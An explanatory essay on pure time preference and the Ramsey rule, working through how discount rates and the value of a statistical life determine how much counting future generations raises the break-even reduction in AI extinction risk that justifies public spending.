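# Pure Time Preference and the Weight of Future Generations in AI Risk Break-Even Estimates

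## Pure time preference and the question it answers

Pure time preference is the practice of giving welfare, or how well people's lives go, less weight only because it comes later. Economists express it as a yearly rate, much like an interest rate. The rate matters to governments, which now face the choice of whether to pay a known cost today to lower the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) ends humanity. They need to know how large the cut in that probability must be to justify the cost, and how much the answer changes once they count people who are not yet born.

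Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent every later life. If each later year counted as much as the present one, the unborn would dominate the total loss, because the future could be very long. If the weight of later years shrinks quickly, the unborn add little. Some economists leave them out of the main calculation. Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) does so in its baseline estimate of what society should spend. A draft from January 2025 also tried counting a future population the size of today's, which raised the best level of spending from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP.

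### Break-even probability and the value of a life

The break-even probability is the smallest reduction in the probability of AI-caused extinction that justifies a given cost. It equals the cost divided by the value of what extinction would destroy. Because the cost is in dollars, the lives lost need a dollar value too. Economists usually use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which governments infer from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of death. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the VSL is $10 million.

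Jones takes a value of a statistical life of about $10 million from the US Environmental Protection Agency and Department of Transportation. He multiplies it by a 1 percent risk of death and gets $100,000 a person, more than the roughly $85,000 that the US economy produces per person in a year. This multiplication probably overstates what people would pay to avoid a large risk, because the value is estimated from their choices about tiny risks and nobody can pay more than they have. The problem mostly disappears for a risk reduction of one in ten thousand.

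Take a country of 100 million people with a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million. The lives of its present inhabitants are worth $1 quadrillion on this measure, so a $10 billion programme breaks even if it cuts the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000. If counting future people makes the total stake ten times as large, a cut of 1 in a million is enough. How much counting future people raises the stake depends heavily on the pure rate of time preference.

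### The pure rate

The pure rate of time preference, written δ (delta), is the yearly rate at which welfare counts for less only because it comes later. If the rate is constant and runs continuously, welfare t years from now has the weight

e^(−δt)

where e is about 2.718. At 0.1 percent a year, welfare a century away keeps 90 percent of its weight, and the weight takes 693 years to halve. At 1 percent it keeps 37 percent and halves every 69 years. At 3 percent it keeps 5 percent and halves every 23 years.

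The rate of pure time preference, δ, discounts welfare only because it comes later. If two equally well-off people suffer equally from the same illness, one in 2030 and one in 2130, a positive δ gives the later illness less weight, even though the two cases differ only in date.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves sets out the sum in which economists normally use this weight (Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*). For each moment in time, they multiply the weight, the number of people alive and the average person's welfare, then add up the results over all of time. The pure rate, δ, affects only the weight. Greaves also points out that the standard discussion takes the number of people as given. Extinction changes that number, and applying the same sum to it means accepting total utilitarianism, the view that one outcome is better than another if it has more total welfare, whoever enjoys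 it. So even someone with no pure time preference (δ = 0) can give the unborn little importance in this calculation, by rejecting the idea that it is good to add happy people to the world.

### Other reasons to discount

Published discount rates often reflect three other reasons why a future benefit might count for less than the same benefit today.

One reason to discount future dollars is that future people may be richer. An extra $100 does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so if average incomes keep rising, $100 delivered in 2130 will do less good than $100 delivered now. This gives no reason to discount future welfare, because it concerns only how much welfare each dollar produces.

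Future people may also never exist. If some other disaster ends humanity in 2080, a benefit planned for 2130 reaches nobody. Someone who cares about all generations equally would still discount the benefit for that chance, as they would any uncertain benefit.

Money can also be invested. At a return of 4 percent, $1 grows to about $55 in a century, so a government that wants to help people in 2130 should ask whether a given project beats investing the money elsewhere. Welfare can't be invested this way, since nobody can save a year of good health in 2030 and have it grow into several by 2130.

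Greaves separates two questions that people tend to confuse when they discount at the return on investment. A government may ask whether a project is better than consuming the money now, which requires a rate that compares people's welfare now with people's welfare when the project pays off. Or it may ask whether the project is better than some other investment, in which case the right rate is the return on that investment. When society saves too little, a project may be better than consumption today but worse than a more productive project that nobody has funded. A break-even probability for AI risk compares spending on AI safety only with consumption, so it does not show that AI safety is the best use of the money.

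Some economists would use the interest rate in credit markets instead, arguing that it reflects how the public actually trades present against future consumption and that a democracy should respect this. But that rate combines impatience, expected growth and risk, so δ cannot be read directly from it.

### The Ramsey rule

Economists combine pure time preference with the effect of growth in a formula that goes back to the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey's 1928 work on saving:

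r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate on consumption, the rate at which an extra dollar's worth of goods loses value to society for each year it is delayed. δ is the pure rate of time preference, and g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person. η (eta) measures how quickly the welfare from an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If consumption rises by 1 percent, that welfare falls by η percent. With η = 1, a dollar does half as much good for someone with twice the consumption, and with η = 2 it does a quarter as much.

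The rule follows from asking what is the most consumption, k, that society should give up today to gain one dollar's worth in t years. The welfare lost is k times the welfare value of a dollar today. The welfare gained is the welfare value of a dollar in t years, multiplied by the weight e^(−δt). Because consumption grows at rate g, a dollar in t years has only e^(−ηgt) times the welfare value of a dollar today. The loss equals the gain when k = e^(−(δ + ηg)t), which means discounting future consumption at the rate δ + ηg.

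For example, the Stern Review, the British government's study of the economics of climate change led by Nicholas Stern, used δ = 0.1 percent, η = 1 and g = 1.3 percent, so r = 0.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 1.4 percent. Over a century, growth at 1.3 percent makes people about 3.7 times as rich, so a dollar then adds only 27 percent as much welfare as a dollar now. Pure time preference reduces that value by about a tenth. A dollar in a hundred years is therefore worth about 25 cents today, and growth accounts for nearly all of the loss.

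Greaves collected the inputs used by other well-known sources, including the climate economists William Nordhaus and Martin Weitzman, the UK Treasury's Green Book (its manual for appraising public spending) and the French government's Lebègue report. The last column below is calculated from r.

| Source | δ (%) | η | g (%) | r (%) | Value today of $1 in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Review | 0.1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 66 cents |
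| Green Book, 2003 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 35 cents |
| Lebègue report, 2005 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 30 cents |
| Nordhaus, 2008 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 22 cents |
| Weitzman, 2007 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 17 cents |

You can tell very little from a consumption discount rate alone about how much its author thinks future people matter. The French report sets the pure rate, δ, at zero, yet its discount rate is almost three times Stern's. Nordhaus's rate is 3.6 points above Stern's, but only 0.9 of those points come from δ, and the rest come from growth and η. Greaves prints 4.5 percent for the Green Book, but the inputs add up to 3.5 percent.

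### Why lives valued in dollars need care

The Ramsey rule applies to dollars, and the VSL puts lives into dollars, so it is tempting to discount future lives at r. That is a mistake if the analyst also holds the VSL at today's level, because richer people pay more to avoid the same risk. Suppose the VSL rises in proportion to income and income grows at the same rate as consumption. Write VSL₀ for today's value. Then:

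1. A life saved in t years is worth VSL₀ × e^(gt) in the dollars of that time.
2. Discounting those dollars at r = δ + ηg gives VSL₀ × e^(gt) × e^(−(δ + ηg)t) = VSL₀ × e^(−(δ + (η − 1)g)t).
3. If η = 1, the growth terms cancel and leave VSL₀ × e^(−δt).

So under these two assumptions the value of future lives in today's dollars shrinks at the pure rate alone.

If δ is 1 percent, η is 1 and g is 2 percent, then r is 3 percent. A VSL of $10 million that grows at 2 percent a year reaches about $74 million in a century. Discounting that to the present at 3 percent gives $3.7 million, the same as discounting $10 million at 1 percent. An analyst who discounts at 3 percent but forgets that the VSL grows would get $0.5 million, less than a seventh of the correct value.

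If the VSL rises by ε percent for each 1 percent rise in income, lives are discounted at δ + (η − ε)g, so growth cancels out only when ε equals η. With η = 2 and a VSL that only keeps pace with income (ε = 1), growth of 2 percent would add 2 points to δ, which over a century matters more than most disagreements about δ. Jones writes that life gets more valuable as people get richer but does not give a figure for ε, though his formulas imply one. He sets η, the curvature of welfare, at 2, and his value of life divides future welfare by the welfare value of a dollar, so it rises roughly with the square of consumption. That puts ε close to 2, so growth has little effect on the discounting of lives.

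### Who has used which rate

The low end of the range is Stern's 0.1 percent, which remains the standard reference point for a near-zero rate. It is an allowance for the chance that humanity dies out, so strictly it is not pure time preference.

Jones's AI paper discounts welfare at about 1 percent a year. Its yearly discount factor is 0.99, equivalent to a continuous rate of 1.005 percent. His baseline leaves out future generations, so the factor applies to the later years of people already alive. It describes how much a person discounts their own future, and applying it to somebody else's life in 2300 takes a further judgement. Jones adds that the factor could also account for other extinction risks. Greaves's table also lists 1 percent for Nordhaus, but that number has a different origin. Spackman (2011), in *Government discounting controversies*, counts Nordhaus among the very few authors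 who require the inputs of the Ramsey rule to reproduce a market rate of return. A δ chosen this way depends on the return on capital and the choice of η, so it is hard to read as a view about the claims of later generations.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner 2026, first posted in 2025) uses a baseline rate of 3 percent, which it calls moderate, and tests values from 0.2 to 5 percent. This is not a clean pure rate either. When the paper counts total instead of average welfare, the 3 percent is the pure rate minus population growth, so if the population grows 1 percent a year, the pure rate is 4 percent. The paper also shows that a constant yearly risk of extinction from other causes is simply added to the rate.

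Official government discount rates combine even more components. The Green Book's 3.5 percent includes 2 points for growth, and the Treasury attributes only 0.5 of the remaining 1.5 points to pure time preference. The other point covers the risk of catastrophe and similar disruptions. Using the whole 3.5 percent as δ would give welfare a century away a weight of 3 percent, while the Treasury's pure rate alone gives 61 percent. Spackman recalls that economists in the 1950s and 60s argued mainly over whether governments should use a time preference rate or the return that private capital could earn. An official rate based on the return to private capital has no δ component.

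The notation is confusing because the same symbol means different things in different papers. Greaves and Spackman write δ for the pure rate. Jones writes δ for the probability of extinction, β for the discount factor and θ for the curvature, which is η in the Ramsey rule. He uses η for the effect of spending on extinction risk. Growiec and Prettner write ρ (rho) for the pure rate and δ for the depreciation of capital. Matt Clancy, an economist who has estimated the returns to science when new technology brings new dangers, writes ρ for a discount factor, so his ρ is close to 1, while Growiec and Prettner's is close to 0.

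## From an endless future to a number of present generations

Suppose the world keeps today's population and quality of life forever. Total welfare is then the same every year, and one year of it is called a world-year. A thousand such years, counted equally, are worth 1,000 world-years. Growth, other disasters and changes in population would alter the future's total welfare, but the steady case is the simplest way to show how discounting turns an endless future into a finite number.

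Clancy (2024) already uses this unit in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* to assess whether faster science is worth the extra danger that somebody engineers a virus that ends civilisation. The answer depends on how many years of current world welfare the long-run future is worth. If biosecurity experts forecast the danger correctly, faster science does net harm once the future is worth more than roughly 100 to 500 such years. If superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) are right, the threshold is roughly 20,000 to 100,000 years.

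A world-year gives only total welfare and does not show who has it because, as Greaves points out, the standard model treats everyone alive at the same moment as equally well off.

### Adding up the years

A constant pure rate multiplies the weight of welfare by the same factor each year. Call the factor β. At 1 percent it is e^(−0.01), or 0.990, so this year counts for 1 world-year, next year for 0.990, the year after for 0.980, and so on without end. Four steps give the total, S:

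1. S = 1 + β + β² + β³ + …
2. Multiply every term by β: βS = β + β² + β³ + …
3. Subtract the second line from the first. Everything cancels except the 1, so S − βS = 1.
4. Therefore S = 1/(1 − β).

The subtraction works only because β is below 1. After n years the running total is (1 − βⁿ)/(1 − β). As n grows, βⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches 1/(1 − β). At 1 percent this is 100.5 world-years. Jones uses a yearly factor of 0.99, which gives exactly 100.

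This sum treats each year's welfare as if it all arrived on 1 January. If it all arrived on 31 December, the opening 1 would drop out and the total would be 99.5. Welfare really arrives all year round, so the natural thing is to cut time into ever thinner slices. A slice of length dt at time t contributes e^(−δt)dt, and the slices up to year T add up to

∫₀ᵀ e^(−δt) dt = (1 − e^(−δT))/δ

As T grows, e^(−δT) approaches zero and the total approaches 1/δ. An endless steady future is therefore worth 1,000 world-years when δ is 0.1 percent, 100 at 1 percent and 33.3 at 3 percent. Greaves writes total welfare both as a yearly sum and as an integral, and remarks that the choice makes no substantive difference. Even at 3 percent, the yearly sum is 33.8, close to the integral's 33.3.

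Investors use the same arithmetic to price a perpetuity, a bond that pays a fixed sum for ever. At an interest rate of 1 percent, a bond that pays $1 a year is worth $100, because $100 in the bank would earn $1 a year for ever. Economists apply this arithmetic to welfare in models of AI risk. *The AI Dilemma*, which summarizes another of Jones's papers for non-economists, describes a discount rate of 5 percent as multiplying one year's welfare by 20, and a rate of 1 percent as multiplying it by 100.

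### A rate of zero

With δ = 0, every year has weight 1, so the total weight up to year T is T, which grows without limit. Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, notes that zero discounting creates deep mathematical problems, including that the total doesn't converge. If one endless future is twice as good as another in every year, both still add up to infinity, so their totals can't rank them.

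In practice, people who reject pure time preference avoid the problem by assuming that the future ends. The total is then the expected number of years, which they have to estimate. Clancy suggests imagining humanity's most likely futures, and cites the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks a population of around 10 billion will last for centuries but not for 50,000 years. Clancy also shows that the result is unstable. Without discounting, a one-in-a-trillion chance that people settle the galaxy, grow a billion times more numerous and last for billions of years is worth at least a million world-years, enough to outweigh every ordinary scenario.

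Any positive constant rate puts a ceiling on the value of a steady future, however long it lasts. Halving the rate δ doubles the ceiling, so small differences between low rates change it greatly. The ceiling is 10,000 world-years at a rate of 0.01 percent and 2,000 at 0.05 percent.

Clancy starts with a value for the future and calculates the discount rate that would produce it. A rate of about 0.05 percent gives 18,967 world-years, and 1.4 percent gives 95. These values are higher than 1/δ because he assumes incomes grow by 1 percent a year. Without growth, the first rate would give only about 1,850. Clancy lists a yearly factor of 0.99526 for the 1.4 percent rate, but this must be an error, because his formula gives 95 only with a factor of about 0.986.

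### Where the value lies

The formula for the total up to year T also gives the share of the endless future's total that falls before that year, 1 − e^(−δT), and the share that falls after it, e^(−δT).

| Pure rate (δ) | Whole future, in world-years | Share in the first century | Half the value falls within | 99 percent falls within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.5% | 693 years | 4,605 years |
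| 1% | 100 | 63% | 69 years | 461 years |
| 3% | 33.3 | 95% | 23 years | 154 years |

At a 3 percent rate of pure time preference, nearly all the value in the sum falls within the lifetimes of people born in the next few decades, so it makes almost no difference whether humanity lasts two hundred years or two million. At 0.1 percent, more than nine-tenths of the value comes after the first century, a period nobody knows much about.

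Nordhaus illustrates this effect on a cost-benefit test by imagining that scientists discover a flaw in the climate system that will cost 0.01 percent of world output every year from 2200, forever. Under the assumptions of the Stern Review, which used a pure rate of 0.1 percent, it would be worth paying about 15 percent of a year's world consumption today, roughly $7 trillion, to remove the flaw. Nordhaus calls this result absurd.

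A simple perpetuity gives a broadly similar result. With the Review's η of 1, losing 0.01 percent of consumption reduces welfare by the same amount whether people are rich or poor, so growth drops out of the calculation. The loss starts 194 years after 2006, and its discounted total is 0.0001 × e^(−194δ)/δ. At a δ of 0.1 percent, that justifies giving up about 8 percent of one year's consumption, around half of Nordhaus's figure. At 1 percent it justifies 0.14 percent, and at 3 percent 0.001 percent. Because the damage begins so late, raising the rate from 0.1 to 3 percent cuts the justified sacrifice by a factor of about 8,000, but cuts the value of the whole future by a factor of only 30.

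### One death now against many later

Discounting likewise gives one death today the same weight as e^(δT) deaths T years from now, provided that each victim loses an equally good remaining life. In *Caring about the Distant Future*, Cowen (2007) tabulates how many future benefits equal one present benefit, with yearly compounding. After a century, the number is 2.7 at a 1 percent discount rate and 19.2 at 3 percent. After 500 years, it is 145 at 1 percent, 2.6 million at 3 percent, and more than 39 billion at 5 percent.

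So at some future date, the deaths of 8 billion people, as many as are now alive, count the same as one death today. Setting e^(δT) equal to 8 billion and taking logarithms gives δT = 22.8. The date is about 22,800 years away at 0.1 percent, 2,280 years away at 1 percent and 760 years away at 3 percent. Because T depends on the logarithm of the number of deaths, a much larger number adds relatively little time. At 3 percent, 80 billion deaths match one present death after about 840 years, only 77 years later than 8 billion do.

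An official in the 1260s who discounted at 3 percent would have cared as much about one death in the next village as about the deaths of everyone alive in the 2020s. Whether anyone should accept such weights is an ethical question that the arithmetic doesn't settle. But they follow directly from holding δ constant, and a lower positive rate only lengthens the time it takes to reach them.

### The present generation's stake

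A break-even probability requires the total stake, including the unborn, as a multiple of the present generation's stake, G, rather than in world-years, because the VSL covers only people who exist. G is the value of the remaining lives of everyone alive today, measured in the same discounted world-years as the total.

If the same number of people are born every year and everyone dies on their eightieth birthday, today's population has equal numbers at every age from 0 to 80. After t years, everyone who is now older than 80 − t has died, so the share still alive is 1 − t/80. Three-quarters of today's people remain after 20 years, half after 40, and none after 80. Births replace deaths, so the population stays the same size. Today's people therefore enjoy 1 − t/80 of the welfare in year t, and people born later enjoy the rest.

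With no discounting, G is the area of a triangle 80 years long and 1 high, which is 40 world-years, the average person's remaining lifespan. With discounting:

1. G = ∫₀⁸⁰ (1 − t/80) e^(−δt) dt
2. The part with the 1 gives (1 − e^(−80δ))/δ.
3. The part with t/80 gives (1 − e^(−80δ))/(80δ²) − e^(−80δ)/δ.
4. Subtracting, G = 1/δ − (1 − e^(−80δ))/(80δ²).

At 1 percent, G is 100 − 68.8 = 31.2 world-years. At 0.1 percent it is 39.0, close to the undiscounted 40, and at 3 percent it is 20.7. A high rate considerably reduces the weight given to the remaining years of people already alive, since a ten-year-old has 70 years left and most of them are far off.

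Step 4 subtracts from 1/δ the discounted welfare of everyone not yet born, which is 961 world-years when δ is 0.1 percent, 68.8 at 1 percent and 12.6 at 3 percent.

Dividing lives into years like this assumes that a life's value is the sum of the value of its moments. Greaves notes that even utilitarians would normally work out how well each whole life goes before adding lives together, and that the two methods agree only under this contested assumption. She defends it on practical grounds, since analysts rarely have the information to do anything else.

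### The multiplier

The multiplier, M, is the value of the whole future divided by the present generation's stake. Write x for 80δ, the rate multiplied by the length of a life. Then

M = (1/δ)/G = x/(x − 1 + e^(−x))

At 1 percent, x is 0.8 and e^(−0.8) is 0.449, so M = 0.8/(0.8 − 1 + 0.449) = 3.2. The same calculation gives 25.7 at 0.1 percent and 1.6 at 3 percent. The present generation accounts for 1 of each total, so unborn people add 24.7 present generations at 0.1 percent, 2.2 at 1 percent and 0.6 at 3 percent.

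As δ rises, M falls more slowly than the value of the future, 1/δ. Raising δ from 1 to 3 percent divides 1/δ by three but only halves M, because the higher rate also shrinks the present generation's stake. M cannot fall below 1, since the whole future includes the people alive now.

For small x there is a shortcut. Expanding e^(−x) as a series turns the denominator into x²/2 − x³/6 and smaller terms, and dividing gives

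M ≈ 2/x + 2/3

The shortcut agrees with the exact value to one decimal place at 0.1 percent. It gives 3.17 at 1 percent (the exact value is 3.21) and 1.5 at 3 percent (the exact value is 1.6). Since 2/x is 1/(40δ), M is easy to estimate for other low rates, such as 0.5 percent, where it is about 5 + 0.67, or 5.7.

Cowen claims that at any positive rate, one life today can be worth more than the entire later survival of humanity. We can also use the multiplier to calculate how far in the future this begins to hold. Everything that happens after year T is worth M × e^(−δT) present generations, and one average life today is worth one eight-billionth of a present generation. The two are equal when T is about 26,000 years at 0.1 percent, 2,400 at 1 percent and 780 at 3 percent.

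At high rates, most of what future generations contribute to the sum comes from people born fairly soon. At 3 percent, 9.6 of the 12.6 world-years that unborn people contribute fall within the next 80 years, while some of today's people are still living, so the unborn in this calculation are largely the children and grandchildren of people now alive. The share that falls within 80 years drops to 24 of 69 world-years at 1 percent and 38 of 961 at 0.1 percent.

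*“Future generations” are already here* (John Q, 2012), a blog post by the economist John Quiggin, takes this point much further. Generations overlap, so a rule that discounts welfare by date also discriminates among people who are alive together. With a pure rate of 3 percent and 25 years between generations, the lifetime welfare of a 50-year-old counts twice as much as that of their child and four times as much as that of their grandchild. A commenter, James Shearer, objected that if people live to 75, a 25-year-old has 50 years left and a 50-year-old has 25, so at 3 percent the younger person's remaining life is worth about 1.5 times as much as the older one's. Both calculations are right, but Quiggin discounts each whole life from its birth, while Shearer counts only the years still to come. Only the remaining years matter for extinction, because nobody can lose years they have already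 lived, and G counts them as Shearer does.

### Other ways to count generations

One shortcut replaces the integral with a sum over generations that follow one another without overlapping. If each lasts 30 years and the present one comes first, the next has weight e^(−30δ), the one after that e^(−60δ), and so on. This geometric series sums to 1/(1 − e^(−30δ)), which gives 33.8, 3.9 and 1.7 generations at the three rates.

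These overshoot M by 32 percent at the lowest rate and 5 percent at the highest. The method assigns the present generation all the welfare of the next 30 years and none after that. But a person of 20 has 60 years left, and a good part of the welfare in the next 30 years will belong to people who are not yet born. The two errors don't cancel, because today's people have 40 world-years ahead of them before discounting, more than the 30 the method assigns them. The length of a generation is also arbitrary. With Quiggin's 25-year generations, the same future contains 40.5 generations at 0.1 percent, 4.5 at 1 percent and 1.9 at 3 percent.

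Another quick method divides 1/δ by 40, the average number of years that people have left. It gives 25 and 2.5 at the two lower rates, which look reasonable. At 3 percent it gives 0.83, which would mean that the present generation and all its descendants together are worth less than the present generation alone, an impossible result as long as life is worth living. The error arises because the method discounts the 33.3 world-years in the numerator but not the 40 in the denominator. It therefore counts a young adult's old age at full weight in the total for the present generation, but at about a quarter of that weight in the total for the present generation and its descendants.

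The same numbers are correct if the planner gives every year within a life full weight and discounts each life only for its date of birth. Each year's newborns make up one-eightieth of the population and have 80 years each to live, so they add one world-year of life. The discounted sum of these additions over an endless future is 1/δ world-years, and dividing by 40 gives 25, 2.5 and 0.83 present generations for the unborn alone. Adding the present generation makes the multiplier 26, 3.5 and 1.83. On this reading 0.83 is sensible, because it leaves out the people already alive.

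M also depends on how long people are assumed to live. If everyone died at 70 instead of 80, M would be 29.2, 3.6 and 1.7. *The AI Dilemma* describes a model that departs further from real populations, with a life expectancy of 100 and the same yearly risk of death at every age. An 80-year-old in that model can expect another 100 years, just like a newborn. The present generation's stake becomes 1/(δ + 0.01), and M becomes 1 + 0.01/δ, or 11, 2 and 1.3. The constant risk simplifies the algebra, but it more than halves the weight of the unborn at the lowest rate.

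When Jones's AI paper counts future people, it includes one future generation the size of today's population. He values each newborn's life at twice the average present life, because the average American is about 40 and has half a life left. The present generation therefore counts as one and the future generation as two, which triples the stake. Jones calls this a quite limited degree of altruism, yet his multiplier of 3 is close to the M of 3.2 that an endless steady future gives at his own discount rate. He leaves out all later generations, which lowers the multiplier, but he also doesn't discount the one he includes, which raises it by nearly as much. With an endless steady future, a pure rate of about 1.1 percent would give a multiplier of 3.

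| Way of counting | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole future in world-years, 1/δ | 1,000 | 100 | 33.3 |
| Present generation's stake in world-years, G | 39.0 | 31.2 | 20.7 |
| **Multiplier, M** | **25.7** | **3.2** | **1.6** |
| Added by unborn people, M − 1 | 24.7 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Successive 30-year generations | 33.8 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Successive 25-year generations | 40.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| 1/δ divided by 40 undiscounted years | 25 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
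| Lives discounted only by date of birth | 26 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Same yearly risk of death at every age, life expectancy 100 | 11 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

### Why the value of a life calls for a discounted stake

The VSL gives a further reason to discount the present generation's own years. Someone who pays to remove a small risk of dying this year is buying a better chance of living all their remaining years, and the amount they pay already reflects how much they care about the distant ones. Jones points out that income is a yearly flow, whereas the VSL covers a stock of perhaps 40 years of life or more.

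His figures allow a rough check. A VSL of $10 million is about 180 times yearly consumption per person in the United States, which was $56,000 in 2023. Spread evenly over 40 years, that is 4.5 years' consumption for each year of life. Discounted at 1 percent, 40 years are worth only 33, which raises the figure to 5.5. According to *The AI Dilemma*, the value of an extra year of life in surveys is about 6 times yearly consumption. That is closer to the discounted figure, though estimates of the VSL vary too much for the comparison to prove anything.

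Mixing the conventions produces the same absurd multiplier in dollars. An analyst who divides $10 million by 40 gets $250,000 per year of life. Multiplying by the 33.3 years that an endless future is worth at 3 percent gives $8.3 million for each person now alive. That total is supposed to cover the person and their share of all later generations, yet it is less than the $10 million for the person alone. Dividing by G = 20.7 instead gives $483,000 per discounted year and a total of $16.1 million, which is the VSL times M.

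Jones mixes the two a little. The risk in his model strikes after ten years, when a 40-year-old will have 30 of their expected 40 years left, so he cuts the $10 million proportionally to $7.5 million. Discounting those years at 1 percent would give $7.9 million, so his figure is about 5 percent too low. Discounting at 3 percent would give $8.5 million, and the error would be large enough to matter.

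All of this assumes that people discount their own later years at the same rate as the government discounts later generations, but the two rates can differ. *The AI Dilemma* models them separately, applying each person's own rate within their life and a social rate between birth dates. If people discount their own future at 1 percent and live exactly 80 years, a newborn's life is worth 55 discounted years instead of 80, and each year's births add 0.69 of a world-year. If the government discounts later births at 0.1 percent, all future births together are worth 688 world-years. Dividing by the present generation's 31.2 and adding 1 gives a multiplier of 23.1, a tenth below the 25.7 for a single rate. The multiplier falls to 19.3 if people discount their own future at 3 percent.

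A government could also overrule its citizens' impatience and discount every year of everyone's life at 0.1 percent. The VSL then understates even the present generation's stake, because it reflects the citizens' 1 percent discount rate. That stake is 39.0 world-years at the government's rate, but the VSL covers only 31.2, so each VSL needs to be raised by a quarter before it is multiplied by M. The whole future is then worth 32 times the combined VSL of everyone alive.

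## Break-even probabilities for a one-off cost

Suppose a government can pay once, today, to make extinction less likely. Write C for the cost, N for the number of people the government counts and v for the VSL. The break-even probability, p*, follows in three steps:

1. Cutting the probability of extinction by p saves pN present lives on average, worth pNv.
2. Extinction would also prevent every later life. Counting those lives multiplies the benefit by M, to pMNv.
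3. The programme breaks even when this benefit equals the cost, so p* = C/(MNv).

M can multiply dollars as well as world-years because the VSL is in effect a price for a person's remaining discounted years.

### A $400 billion programme

At a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. A $400 billion programme costs each of them about $1,200, or 1.4 percent of a year's output per person, which is small enough for the VSL to be a fair guide. Counting only these people, the programme breaks even if it cuts the probability that they all die by $400 billion divided by $3.4 quadrillion, or about 1 in 8,500.

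| Who counts | M | Value at stake | Break-even cut | Worth paying for a cut of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present people only | 1 | $3.4 quadrillion | 1 in 8,500 | $3.4 trillion |
| Everyone, δ = 3% | 1.6 | $5.5 quadrillion | 1 in 13,700 | $5.5 trillion |
| Everyone, δ = 1% | 3.2 | $10.9 quadrillion | 1 in 27,000 | $10.9 trillion |
| Everyone, δ = 0.1% | 25.7 | $87 quadrillion | 1 in 218,000 | $87 trillion |

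At a 3 percent discount rate, counting every future American changes the break-even probability by a factor of 1.6. The choice of VSL matters more, since the US Department of Transportation's range of about $7 million to $16.5 million changes the probability by a factor of 2.4. At 0.1 percent, counting future Americans matters far more than the choice of VSL.

The formula assumes that the whole cost and the danger both fall now. If the danger were ten years away, some of today's people would have died of other causes by then, and everybody's remaining years would count for less. With that delay and a pure rate of 1 percent, the break-even cut would be 1 in 6,100 for present people and 1 in 24,700 for everyone, so delay weakens the case based on present people more than the case based on the whole future.

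These estimates also assume that the disaster kills everyone. If it killed 5/9 of people and the survivors rebuilt, the break-even cut in risk, counting only present people, would rise to 1 in 4,700. Most later generations would still be born, so multiplying by M would be wrong.

Finally, the calculation assumes that a future life is worth as much as a present one before discounting. People in 2200 may live longer and better lives than people now, or worse ones.

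### Where the $400 billion comes from

The cost comes from Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, which prices a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. The itemised costs total $319.6 billion, and Shulman and Thornley use $400 billion to be safe. Of the itemised total, about $176 billion is for the Biden administration's plans against pandemics, $122 billion is for a network to look for new pathogens in waterways and wastewater, and up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance.

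Their calculation of the benefit runs as follows:

1. The programme cuts the probability of a global catastrophe in the next decade by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. By a global catastrophe they mean an event that kills at least 5 billion people.
2. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035, so an American's chance of dying in such an event is at least 5/9. Each American's risk of death therefore falls by about 0.055 points.
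3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
4. At $7 million a life, the lowest of the Department of Transportation's figures, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. All the costs come at the start and all the benefits at the end of the decade. Ten years of discounting at 7 percent divides the benefit by 1.97 and leaves $646 billion.

The programme passes, with $1.60 of benefit per dollar of cost. Most of these inputs are deliberately pessimistic. The 7 percent rate is the highest that the US regulatory office tells agencies to use, and it halves the benefit. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the cut than 0.1. With a 0.5-point cut, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3 percent rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

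The 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is the least secure number. It rests on a thought experiment about a huge set of worlds that fit everything we know about ours. They find it plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in every thousand of those worlds. They put the total risk this decade at about 1.85 percent, based on the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century (10 percent for AI, 3 for engineered pandemics and 5 for nuclear war). The programme would therefore have to remove about one-eighteenth of the risk. Even that small share is uncertain, because nobody has measured how any of the programme's measures affects the chance of a catastrophe.

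Their inputs imply a break-even cut of about 1 in 1,600, five times as large as the 1 in 8,500 above. The lower VSL accounts for a factor of 1.4, the 5/9 chance of death for 1.8 and the discounting for 2. The two calculations also concern different events, since a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people leaves up to 4 billion alive. Shulman and Thornley's 0.1 points covers three kinds of disaster, and only about 3 percent of the itemised money goes to AI, so their figure does not estimate what $400 billion of AI safety research would achieve.

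Their $646 billion includes a few people not yet born, the children who will arrive before 2035. Using population projections, they calculate that Americans already alive would have about 80 percent of the life-years saved, worth $517 billion. (A steady population in which everyone lives to 80 gives 77 percent.) The benefit to living Americans alone therefore exceeds the programme's cost by 29 percent. The margin is smaller if one values years of life instead of lives. At $100,000 for a year of healthy life, they get a benefit of $412 billion.

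### Why Shulman and Thornley leave future generations out

Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism, a particular concern that humanity's long-term future goes well. But they don't want governments to base catastrophe policy on the claim that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. Many voters reject that claim, and a government that acted on it would impose enormous costs on the living in return for tiny reductions in risk.

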